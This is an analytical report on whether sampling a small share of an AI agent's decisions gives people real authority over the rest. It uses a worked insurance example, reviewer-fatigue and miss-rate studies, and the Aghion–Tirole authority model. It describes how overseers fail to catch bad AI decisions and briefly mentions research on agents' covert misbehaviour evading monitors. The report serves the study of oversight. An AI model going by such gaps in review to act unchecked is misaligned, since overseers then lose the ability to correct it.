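# Sampled Human Review of AI Decisions and Whether It Amounts to Authority

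## The question and a worked case

In sampled human review, people examine some of an AI system's decisions and rely on that examination for the rest. It is a form of human oversight, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. One person can check a few dozen decisions a day, but AI agents can make far more than any staff could read, so the people in charge look at a random sample, cases selected by a rule, or a statistical summary. Those who build and study these systems disagree about whether the people in charge then have authority over the decisions nobody looked at.

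### What an agent decides

Researchers have not settled on a single definition of an AI agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses a workable one: an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. A tool here is a function the system can call, for instance to look up an insurance policy or issue a payment. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) contrasts agents with ordinary software, whose programmers largely write out in advance how it will respond to each input. An agent built on a large language model works out its next step while it runs, and it may take steps its builders never listed.

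A person gives an AI agent a goal, the model turns the goal into a plan, and connected software carries the plan out. Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* that users therefore delegate discretion, the judgment about how to do the task, as well as action. For example, an insurer that has an agent settle a claim under the policy also lets the agent decide which documents to check and how to interpret a blurred receipt.

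In this report, a decision is a choice by an agent that takes effect unless somebody stops or reverses it. Examples include making a payment, refusing to pay, changing a program's code and sending a message to a customer. Anthropic grouped 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents, and the groups included putting bug fixes into live web applications, trading cryptocurrency and sending meeting reminders. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or simulated. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering.

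How many decisions an agent has made depends on what counts as a decision. The insurer Allianz runs a system in Australia for claims on food that spoils during a power cut. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven agents that work on each claim, each with its own task: planning the work, guarding data security, confirming that the policy covers the loss, looking for a matching weather event, checking for fraud, setting the amount and writing a summary. The agents make several judgments, any of which could be wrong, that lead to a single payout. The worked case below counts each settled claim as one decision. A reviewer still has to check the intermediate judgments, which is part of why a careful review takes minutes.

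### Four ways to review

**Full review** means that a person must approve every decision. A charity whose treasurer signs every cheque works this way. As Allianz described it in November 2025, the Australian system did too. The summary went to a claims professional, who made the payment decision, and the company stated that it never automated payouts. Allianz's March 2026 account, *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, instead emphasises that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers. The two descriptions leave it unclear whether a person still confirms each payout, and therefore whether the system still has full review.

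**Random sampling** means choosing decisions for review by chance, so that every decision has a known probability of being picked. For example, a warehouse manager might have a computer randomly pick 50 of the day's 5,000 parcels to open. Each parcel then has a 1 in 100 chance of being opened. If the manager instead opens the 50 parcels nearest the door, nobody can say what chance a parcel at the back had.

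**Escalation** means that a decision reaches a person only when it is flagged by a rule, a classifier (a program that sorts cases into types), the agent itself or an affected party. For example, a shop assistant may give refunds of up to $100 but must call the supervisor for anything larger. Some insurers already handle claims this way. Lemonade, an American insurer, states in its annual report for 2025 that it automated roughly 55% of its claims, and that its claims bot refers claims to human experts if it lacks the authority to settle them or if they raise concerns. Allianz fully automated 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims in 2025, and sends cases to people when the system is uncertain.

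Luo and Leon-Garcia describe four possible outcomes when software checks an action that an agent proposes. The software can allow the action, block it, alter it (for example, by deleting private data) or escalate it by pausing it for a human. No one sees the first three outcomes as they happen.

**Statistical audit** means using a sample to reach a conclusion about all decisions of a kind, with a stated level of confidence. Suppose a bottling plant draws 300 bottles at random from a very large run and finds none underfilled. The plant can then state with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 bottles in the run are underfilled. The plant samples the same way the warehouse manager does, but it also draws a conclusion about the bottles that nobody measured. A running summary is looser. Allianz, for example, has management dashboards that compare the AI system's outputs with actual claim outcomes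 to catch deviations early. This is useful, but a dashboard by itself doesn't provide a stated level of confidence.

Organisations move between these arrangements and mix them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, began with full review as its default, so users had to approve each command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026 the company made escalation the default on most plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a classifier now checks the agent's actions, and manual approval returns only if the agent cannot make progress, defined as three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a mixture from the start, with automated policy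 for low-risk, reversible actions and human review for irreversible, novel or high-impact ones.

### An insurer with a million claims a month

This case is invented, and its numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy. An insurer's AI agents decide 1,000,000 claims a month. They pay some in full, pay some in part and refuse the rest. Ten people each have 120 hours a month to review claims.

| Quantity | Amount per month |
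|---|---|
| Claims the agents decide | 1,000,000 |
| Review time (10 reviewers × 120 hours) | 72,000 minutes |
| Time for one careful review | 12 minutes |
| Claims the reviewers examine | 6,000 |
| Coverage | 0.6% |
| Claims nobody examines | 994,000 |

Coverage is the share of all decisions that a person examines. The reviewers work for an overseer, the person or body entitled to direct the agents and answerable for what they do. Here the overseer is the insurer's management. A bad decision is one that the overseer would reject after examining it fully. It can be an overpayment or a refusal that the policy does not support. Because the definition takes management's standpoint, a harsh refusal that management would stand by after reading the whole file does not count as bad, even if the customer would win in court.

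This insurer cannot fully review every claim. At 12 minutes each, a million claims would take 12 million minutes, which would require 1,667 reviewers working the same hours as the current ten. Those ten could look at every claim only if they spent 4.3 seconds on each. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes that every organisation set a maximum sustainable load per reviewer, and that a system exceeding it must slow down, pause its less important agents or take on more reviewers. If the insurer slowed down to its reviewers' pace, it would settle 6,000 claims a month and the other customers would have to wait.

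Real insurers have not gone this far. The figures from Lemonade and Allianz put full automation at about half of claims, and Allianz's figure covers only one product in one country. But insurers have automated enough to interest regulators. PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* reports that American state regulators are piloting a tool in 12 states to assess how insurers use AI in claims, underwriting and fraud detection.

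The coverage figure doesn't specify which 6,000 claims the reviewers read. They could draw them at random, take the 6,000 that a classifier ranks as most suspicious, or split their time between the two methods. Coverage is 0.6% in each case, but the reviewers learn different things. If 1 claim in 100 is decided badly, the month contains 10,000 bad decisions. A random sample of 6,000 claims would include about 60 of them and miss about 9,940. A good classifier might find many more than 60, but the reviewers would learn little about how common bad decisions are among the claims it didn't select.

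### The dispute

One side holds that people can govern all of an AI's decisions by reviewing a well-chosen 0.6% of them. Financial auditors sign an opinion on a company's accounts after testing a fraction of its transactions, and some courts have used a sample of claims to decide what a party owes on thousands of others. Anthropic gives the best short statement of this view for AI agents. It says effective oversight requires only "being in a position to intervene when it matters", so a person need not approve every action.

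Anthropic bases this on the behaviour of Claude Code users. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is above 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, though the company notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that software is unusually easy to test. A programmer with a session open can also step in more easily than a claims reviewer who will never open 994,000 of the files.

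Another argument for this side is that spreading a fixed amount of human attention over every case leaves less scrutiny for each one, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) observes. The paper cites a 2025 experiment in which sending selected cases to people, instead of using blanket oversight, raised the rate of detection by about 15 percent while false alarms stayed at 1 in 100. The experiment used an artificial setting built around covert misbehaviour by agents, so the 15 percent may not carry over to insurance claims. The limit on attention still applies to them, because reviewers with enough time to spend twelve minutes on each of 6,000 claims would have only about four seconds for each of a million, which is hardly enough for a review.

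*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) is about a much larger danger, the permanent loss of human influence over civilisation, but its distinction between delegating decisions and losing agency also applies to the insurer. Delegation alone does not establish that people have lost their agency, since they may retain effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The insurer's management can rewrite the instructions that all its agents follow, or stop letting them refuse claims. If reviewers find 60 bad decisions in a random sample of 6,000, management knows that the rate is about 1% and can change how every claim is handled next month, including those no reviewer will read.

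The other side holds that the agents govern the remaining 994,000 claims and the humans only appear to. Passi and Singh argue that when users have too little visibility or control, oversight becomes "nominal" and offers "the appearance of supervision without the conditions needed to act on it". Mitchell and colleagues likewise write that "the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight", and add that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them.

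The objection is concrete for customers whose claims fell outside the 6,000. An agent judged the blurred receipt, and its decision stood without any employee considering it. Management may know that about 1% of decisions are bad without knowing which 9,940 of the unread files contain them, yet it remains answerable for them all. Passi and Singh warn of this position, in which people stay formally accountable while losing track of how decisions were made. They borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is better placed to absorb blame than to prevent harm.

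*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives a legal version of the objection. It takes meaningful oversight to require that people can monitor agents in real time and override them where necessary. A reviewer who reads a claim a week after it was paid meets neither condition for that claim, or for the claims nobody reads. A formal checkpoint doesn't guarantee human oversight either. Luo and Leon-Garcia tested a prototype that paused certain actions for human approval, but they had a script approve every request so that the test runs could finish unattended. This was a reasonable way to test the mechanism, which worked without anyone reviewing the requests.

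This side's argument also has a gap. Passi and Singh did their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists try out agents on research tasks, and observed how difficult it is to follow one agent's work closely. They did not study an institution that samples its agents' decisions by design. They also do not ask for full review, and they grant that agents lose much of their practical value if users have to review every action.

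Both sides agree that the insurer's management may overrule the decision on any claim it chooses to look at. This right to decide is formal authority. They disagree about whether management also has real authority, meaning effective control over the decisions, for the 994,000 claims that no reviewer opens.

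## How many AI decisions people can review, and how well

The coverage of any review arrangement depends on the time reviewers have, the number of decisions and the time one review takes:

coverage = reviewer minutes ÷ (decisions × minutes per review)

For the insurer in the worked case, coverage is 72,000 ÷ (1,000,000 × 12), or 0.6%. If the agents decide 2,000,000 claims a month and nothing else changes, coverage halves to 0.3%. To keep it at 0.6%, management would need twenty reviewers, or reviews that take six minutes. If the agents still get 1 claim in 100 wrong, their bad decisions double to 20,000 a month, but a random sample of 6,000 claims still contains only about 60 of them.

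Under full review, each decision waits until somebody reads it, so a queue forms when reviewers run short of time. The ten reviewers clear 6,000 claims a month. If 6,100 arrive each month, the backlog grows by 100 claims a month and never levels off. With a million arrivals, the first month alone would leave 994,000 unread claims, almost fourteen years of work for the same ten people. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns of oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene. An overseer who insists on full review, but cannot accept the queue or add staff, has to cut the time per claim, to 4.3 seconds in the insurer's case.

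### What one company did when the volume rose

Much of the current evidence on how much people can review comes from software, where programmers submit their work as pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change that a colleague normally reads before the programmer merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months.

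The average active developer at the company opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The researchers attribute only part of this increase to AI tools (their more cautious estimate is that the tools multiplied a given developer's pull requests by 1.46), but reviewers had to handle all of it. Across the company, the number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so the load on each reviewer about doubled.

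| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The coverage formula closely matches one row of this table. If reviewers as a group had 1.5 times the minutes, faced 3.1 times the work and spent as long as before on each review, coverage would fall to 48% of its old level. For reviews with a written comment, that means a drop from 39% to 19%, and the actual figure was 21%. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A silent approval can follow a careful reading that found no problems, so these figures don't prove that anybody stopped reading.

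The company's reviews did not get faster either. Before volume rose sharply, the slowest tenth of the pull requests that received a commented review took more than about 63 hours from first edit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by having work bypass human review.

The company's records show no collapse in quality. Developers kept merging nearly the same share of pull requests, and the share that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) fell slightly. Developers who submitted AI-written changes were also no more likely to need a bug fix within two weeks, after He and colleagues adjusted for how busy those developers were.

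He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and it is hard to conclude more from it. A flat merge rate is weak evidence about review, because lenient reviewers merge bad changes as readily as good ones. Reverts are better evidence, but they happen only after someone notices a fault, and code that will be very hard to maintain in two years causes no revert today. Even if quality did hold up, the data can't show whether the AI reviewers caught what people no longer looked for, or whether the comments people used to write had rarely caught serious faults in the first place.

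An insurer could learn even less from such figures. Users tend to notice when software breaks, but a customer who was paid too much has no reason to report it, and one whose claim the agent wrongly refused may accept the decision, so the insurer's count of reversed decisions could stay flat even if nobody reviewed them.

He and colleagues chose an unusually favourable company, with no limits on AI spending and many new projects, and regard its gains as an upper bound. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) also found pressure on reviewers. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, they interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Of the respondents, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since colleagues began writing code with AI, while 22% said it had become easier. Another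 question found that 47% more often did a less thorough review than they wanted, while 19% did so less often. Only 9% of the developers invited took part, and those with the heaviest load may have been more likely to respond.

The interviews also suggest that each review takes more time than it used to. Reviewers used to read a trusted colleague's code lightly. Now they often can't tell whether the colleague has looked at it, so one interviewee gives every change the scrutiny he would give an intern's. Changes are also bigger, with the median pull request at He and colleagues' company growing from 35 lines to 61. Both terms in the formula's denominator can therefore rise together. Using AI to help with reviews was not associated with less difficulty keeping up.

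The evidence from public code is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI, but the gap vanished when the data were weighted by contributor, so it seems to come from a limited number of very active accounts. Among heavily automated contributors, whom the paper calls fleet operators, the rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before any AI use was detectable.

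### The measurability gap

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic theory on the same shortage of human checking. In their theory, the cost of automating a task falls steeply as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result falls slowly if at all, because checking takes a person's time and the consequences of a mistake may take long to appear. They use the term "measurability gap" for the difference between what agents can carry out and what people can afford to verify.

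Whether the insurer in the worked case can afford to review every claim depends partly on how much bad decisions cost it. Suppose a reviewer costs $40 an hour. A twelve-minute review then costs $8, and reviewing every claim would cost $8 million a month. If 1 decision in 100 is bad, the insurer pays $800 for each bad decision its reviewers come across, so full review pays for itself only if the average bad decision costs the insurer more than that. A wrongful refusal costs the insurer nothing at the time, and because the customer bears the loss, the insurer may never count it.

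Catalini and colleagues call the region where automation is cheap but verification is unaffordable the "runaway risk zone", and they expect it to grow. A firm in that zone gains by letting AI agents act unchecked, while other people bear part of the risk.

This expectation follows mostly from the model's assumptions. If one cost falls exponentially and human limits keep the other high, the gap between them has to widen. In support, Catalini and colleagues observe that the first AI products to catch on were ones whose output a person can check in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. That fits the theory, but it doesn't measure what checking costs or how fast that cost is changing. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a press statement on the paper, lists among the "key findings" that biology fixes the time a person needs to check AI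 work, although in the model this is closer to a premise.

It is also too strong as a general claim. An insurer that shows the policy clause, the receipt and the agent's reasoning on one screen might cut a review from twelve minutes to eight, and Catalini and colleagues themselves urge firms to invest in such tools. The closest thing to a measurement comes from He and colleagues' company, where commented reviews per person stayed flat for more than two years while output tripled. But that is one company, and code is comparatively easy to check. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that programs can test other programs and that coding errors surface quickly, whereas legal work needs a qualified practitioner to assess it. Claims decisions are probably harder to check than code but easier than legal work.

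### What reviewers miss

The coverage formula counts the claims that somebody has read, but not the bad decisions that a reader lets through. The miss rate is the share of bad decisions that a reviewer or a flagging rule passes as good.

Anthropic reported approval fatigue among users of Claude Code. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% of developers felt more mentally drained by code review than before AI-written code arrived, and 53% had less patience and focus for it. An interviewee said of his colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

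Even a rested reviewer is open to the biases that Mitchell and colleagues list. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. People are also more likely to agree with a decision if they see it before forming their own view, an effect called anchoring. Claims reviewers are prone to anchoring because the file already contains the agent's decision and reasons. The insurer could hide the decision until the reviewer has recorded a judgment, but working out each claim from scratch would take more than twelve minutes, so reviewers would check fewer claims.

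Bad decisions are also hard to catch because they are rare. In visual search experiments, people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag, and report when there is none. When Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% in an artificial baggage-screening task, the miss rate went up fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of the targets when these appear in at most one image in ten. It also cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though those figures come from real work, where rarity is only one of the difficulties. Radiologists who screen for breast cancer in North America look for three or four cases per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic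 research in medical image perception*, while the insurer's reviewers look for ten bad decisions per 1,000 claims.

When people search for two kinds of target at once, they also miss more of one kind if it is rarer than the other. In an experiment reported in *How did I miss that?*, observers looked for particular objects and, at the same time, for anything belonging to a broad category. They missed 23% of the category targets when both kinds were equally common and 37.5% when the category targets were rarer. If most of the insurer's bad decisions are overpayments, its reviewers may get good at spotting those and overlook the occasional wrongful refusal.

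Researchers have found this effect hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was mixing in short bursts of trials with many targets and telling people how they had done, but it also made people report more targets that weren't there. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared searches for targets that appeared 10% and 50% of the time, with 60 participants, and traced most of the misses of rare targets to drifting attention. That would help explain why slowing people down did not help, since people whose attention has drifted may not use the extra time to search.

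These percentages can't be applied directly to insurance, because an observer in a laboratory glances at a picture for a few seconds, while a claims reviewer compares documents and applies a policy. But claims reviewers probably also miss a larger share of bad decisions when bad decisions are rare, because boredom and the habit of answering "nothing wrong" don't depend on pictures. Drawing the claims at random doesn't help, since a random sample contains bad decisions at about the same low rate as the whole. Improving the agents could even raise the miss rate, because reviewers would see bad decisions less often.

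### An experiment on overseeing an agent

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people catch an agent's mistakes when nothing draws attention to them. Each of 36 participants worked through six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained why. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which broke a written requirement but passed the checks. The researchers had warned all participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

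Participants failed to fix 43 (61%) of the 71 silent defects for which the study has results. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but often their checks were not relevant to the requirements. One task asked for a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants made a check relevant to the requirements in 40 cases and produced evidence of the defect in 35. In five of those 35, they looked at the evidence but did not understand what it meant.

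Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. The longer figure includes the time spent repairing the defect, so the gap doesn't show that another five minutes would have been enough to resolve the rest. The seven advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects, while the six beginners resolved 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

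One task in three in this experiment had a silent defect, and participants still missed most of them. A claims reviewer who sees one bad decision in a hundred works under worse conditions. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If scrutiny does fade after a single success, the claims reviewer will rarely be fully alert. Like the miss rates from visual search, the overall miss rate here can't be assumed to hold in other settings, because it depends on which tasks were chosen. Participants resolved 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another.

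Professionals take some of the same shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at one large technology company, about how they oversee coding agents. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, though the silent defects show that incorrect code can pass. Overall, the developers aimed for efficient oversight and accepted that it would be imperfect.

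They also did a good deal of oversight that the coverage formula leaves out. Besides reviewing the result, they restricted what an agent could do before giving it a task, worked out a plan with it and watched it run. An insurer's management can set restrictions and work out a plan with the agent for all million claims at once, so low coverage doesn't by itself mean that people have little influence on the decisions.

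### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people get worse at overseeing AI agents as they do it over time. The reasoning goes back to a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge on the "irony of automation". The more work a machine takes over, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is on the rare occasion when the machine fails. A claims handler who approves an agent's settlements, for example, gets far less practice at spotting doctored receipts than one who settles fifty claims a week, and a newcomer may never acquire the skill. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers train AI models partly on human feedback, so careless approval may reinforce an agent's mistakes in its next version.

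Firms have traditionally trained their experts by giving juniors routine work. Catalini and colleagues also argue that if agents do this work, the supply of people able to check them will shrink just as the demand for checking grows.

The evidence for a decline is suggestive. In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues collect research from several fields on lost skills, weakened vigilance and overreliance, but much of it concerns people who use automation rather than people whose job is to audit it. The survey by Newman and colleagues is partly consistent with a decline. In it, 62% of respondents felt that reviewing had become less of an opportunity to mentor colleagues, but respondents were almost evenly split on whether it had become less useful for understanding their own codebase.

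Some evidence also suggests that practice helps. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants resolved 28% of the silent defects in the first round. After seeing how their solutions had performed, they resolved 51% in the second. Their confidence hardly changed, and they did not check more often, but more of their checks were in the right place. Dissanayake and colleagues caution that participants may also have been getting used to the tasks. Still, the result suggests that the quality of review depends heavily on whether reviewers find out what they missed. In ordinary work they usually don't, because a bad claim that a reviewer approves looks the same in the records as a good one. An insurer could plant known bad claims among the real ones and track each reviewer's miss rate for a year or two. That would give reviewers feedback and directly test Mitchell and colleagues' assertion.

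### Many quick reviews or a few careful ones

The insurer can spend its 72,000 minutes on a glance at every claim or on a careful reading of 6,000. The yield of either plan is

bad decisions caught = claims reviewed × share that are bad × (1 − miss rate)

If careful reviewers miss 20% of the bad decisions they read, they catch 48 of the 60 in a random sample of 6,000 claims. A full review at 4.3 seconds per claim covers all 10,000 bad decisions, so it would catch fewer than 48 only if reviewers missed more than 99.5% of them.

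Full review can exceed that threshold with little effort. If 1 bad decision in 100 is glaring, like a payment of $90,000 on a policy with a limit of $9,000, and a tired reviewer notices half of those, full review catches 50. It catches fewer bad decisions than the random sample only when reviewers approve claims almost unread, though having 4.3 seconds per claim encourages that. The same reasoning applies to less extreme choices. Cutting review time from twelve minutes per claim to six doubles the number of claims read, so reviewers catch more bad decisions as long as their success rate falls by less than half, here from 80% to anything above 40%.

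Careful review does much better if the claims aren't picked at random, and the table assumes that a classifier selects the 6,000. The last two columns give the miss rate above which full review at 4.3 seconds catches fewer bad decisions than careful review. One column assumes that careful reviewers miss 20% of bad decisions, and the other assumes that they miss 60%, roughly the rate in *Looks Fine to Me*.

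| How the 6,000 claims are chosen | Bad decisions among them | Threshold if careful reviewers miss 20% | Threshold if they miss 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 60 | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Classifier, 1 in 10 is bad | 600 | 95.2% | 97.6% |
| Classifier, 3 in 10 are bad | 1,800 | 85.6% | 92.8% |
| Perfect classifier, all are bad | 6,000 | 52% | 76% |

No study has measured how many bad claims a person misses at 4.3 seconds each. If reviewers missed 95%, the worst rate reported for baggage screeners in the visual search literature, full review would catch 500 bad decisions a month. That is about ten times as many as a careful random sample would catch, and slightly more than careful reviewers would catch using the weaker classifier. With the classifier that is right three times in ten, careful reviewers who miss 20% would catch 1,440, and even those who miss 60% would catch 720. The case against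 hasty full review is therefore strong only when the insurer has a good way of finding suspicious claims.

These calculations overstate how well full review works because they leave out false alarms. A month's claims include 990,000 good decisions. If reviewers working at 4.3 seconds a claim wrongly stop 1 good decision in 100, they delay 9,900 customers, and reviewing those files properly would take 118,800 minutes. The ten reviewers have only 72,000 minutes, all of which they already use for the 4.3-second checks.

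## Formal authority and real authority

People at the top of an organisation often have the right to make decisions that others in effect make for them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes this pattern at several levels of large companies. Shareholders have limited control over the directors, top executives may dominate the directors, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose. The two economists built a mathematical model to explain how this can happen even when nobody disobeys.

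### Why an uninformed principal approves

The model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who works for her. In the worked case, the insurer's management corresponds to the principal. Economists use "agent" for anyone who acts on another's behalf, so "subordinate" is clearer in a discussion of AI agents.

Suppose the head of a retail chain (the principal) wants to open a shop, and a regional manager looks for a site. Several sites look alike at first, and at least one would be ruinous. The best site for the company would bring the principal a profit of B. The manager's favourite, perhaps one close to his home, is worth b to him and would earn the principal αB on average. The number α (alpha) measures the congruence of their interests. At α = 1, his favourite is as good for her as the best site, and near zero it is worth almost nothing to her.

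Neither of them knows what the sites are worth without investigating. The principal learns everything with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. She chooses E, and the time and effort cost her g(E), which rises ever more steeply. The manager likewise becomes informed with probability e, at a cost to himself. He then makes a proposal, and she decides. Her expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

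The first term covers the case where she is informed and picks her own favourite. The second covers the case where she is uninformed but the manager is informed, so she accepts his proposal. If neither is informed, they open no shop and she earns nothing. The last term is the cost of her investigation. For example, if B is $100, α is 0.8, E is 0.1 and e is 0.9, she expects $10 from her own choices and $64.80 from the manager's, before subtracting that cost.

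An uninformed principal accepts the manager's proposal because her other options are worse. If she picked a site herself, she might pick the ruinous one, and if she opened no shop, she would earn nothing. His proposal earns her αB on average, which is positive whenever α is above zero. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping. She keeps formal authority, but the manager has real authority because his preference determines the site.

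The same reasoning applies to an insurance claim that management hasn't read. If 99% of the agents' decisions are good, overturning one at random would probably replace a good decision with a bad one, so management lets the agents' decision stand.

An uninformed principal still has some power if the subordinate can give her evidence that is easy to check. Aghion and Tirole note that if some proposals would lose her money, she can withhold approval until the subordinate shows that his proposal isn't one of them. Similarly, an insurer could have software block every refusal that doesn't cite a policy clause, without anyone reading the file.

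### Many subordinates and the case for overload

The principal investigates more when the stakes are high, when α is low and when the subordinate is poorly informed. The subordinate investigates less when the principal investigates more, because she is then more likely to overrule him and waste his work.

Aghion and Tirole extend the model to a principal with m subordinates, each with a separate project. Her attention to all of them adds up, so each extra bit of checking costs more than the last. To get numbers, let B and b both equal 1, and let each person's cost be half the square of their total effort. The principal raises E until the gain from knowing slightly more about one project, 1 − αe, equals the extra cost, mE. Each subordinate raises e until it equals 1 − E. Combining the two conditions gives

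E = (1 − α) ÷ (m − α)

The table uses α = 0.5. Its last column is (1 − E)e, the chance that a subordinate's proposal goes through because the principal knows nothing about it.

| Subordinates (m) | Chance the principal is informed about each project (E) | Chance each subordinate is informed (e) | Chance the subordinate has real authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.053 | 0.947 | 0.90 |
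| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |

With a thousand subordinates, the principal has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being informed about any given project, although she could overrule any of them. These costs are arbitrary, so the probabilities don't describe the insurer. (They also make a principal with one subordinate investigate until she is certain, which Aghion and Tirole rule out by assuming that the last step to certainty is prohibitively costly.) But once m is large, doubling it roughly halves E, just as doubling the number of claims halves coverage.

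Low coverage can also reflect trust. With ten subordinates, raising α from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts E from 0.053 to 0.011, because the principal has less to gain from checking. The coverage figure alone therefore doesn't show whether an insurer that reads 0.6% of its claims is overwhelmed or trusts its agents.

Aghion and Tirole also argue that some overload is good for the principal. Each additional subordinate brings in revenue but carries a fixed cost and takes up scarce attention. He also makes the principal less likely to interfere with the others, so they work harder to find good projects. At the best number of subordinates, the net gain from adding one more is zero. Since part of that gain comes from the others' extra initiative, the last subordinate would not be worth having if everyone's behaviour stayed the same. They also consider whether the principal could instead have fewer subordinates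 and promise to spend her spare time playing golf. Her subordinates wouldn't believe her, because she would want to check their work once she had time, whereas they can see that an overloaded principal has none.

This argument depends on people making less effort when they expect to be overruled. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapt the model to a principal with both a human subordinate and an AI system, and assume that the AI has no significant effort costs. An insurer therefore can't expect its AI agents to check receipts more carefully when its reviewers are busy. Overloading the reviewers may still save the insurer money, but without the increase in subordinates' effort that made it attractive in the original model.

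A capable AI can still reduce human effort. In Athey and colleagues' model, the person may "fall asleep at the wheel" when the AI makes most of the choices. In their example with quadratic costs, a principal whose human subordinate has an α of 0.8 is better off with no AI than with one that holds the final decision and is informed less than 75% of the time, because the lost human effort outweighs what the AI adds. The insurer's arrangement is different, since its people check the AI's work, but they could also make less effort if they expect that work to be right.

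The meaning of α also changes. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that economists' assumption of divergent interests doesn't carry over to AI agents. An AI agent isn't pursuing a career or a shorter commute, but training may have given it dispositions that differ from what the principal wants, and these may drift. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly grants that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but warns that they may still behave in undesirable ways. For the insurer, α can then stand for how good the agents' choices are on average, compared with those a fully informed management would make.

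In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal knows α, so rubber-stamping is a sensible choice for her. An insurer that deploys new agents doesn't know α. Unless management finds out how good the agents' decisions are, it has no comparable reason to let them stand.

### Overruling afterwards, at a cost

In the basic model, the principal decides before anything happens, but much sampled review happens after the agents have acted. Aghion and Tirole describe a similar arrangement called "contingent delegation". The subordinate acts without approval, and the principal may evaluate the result and reverse it at a cost c. She reverses it only if she would gain more than c. They compare this to a president who governs without prior approval but whom a legislature can remove through the costly procedure of impeachment.

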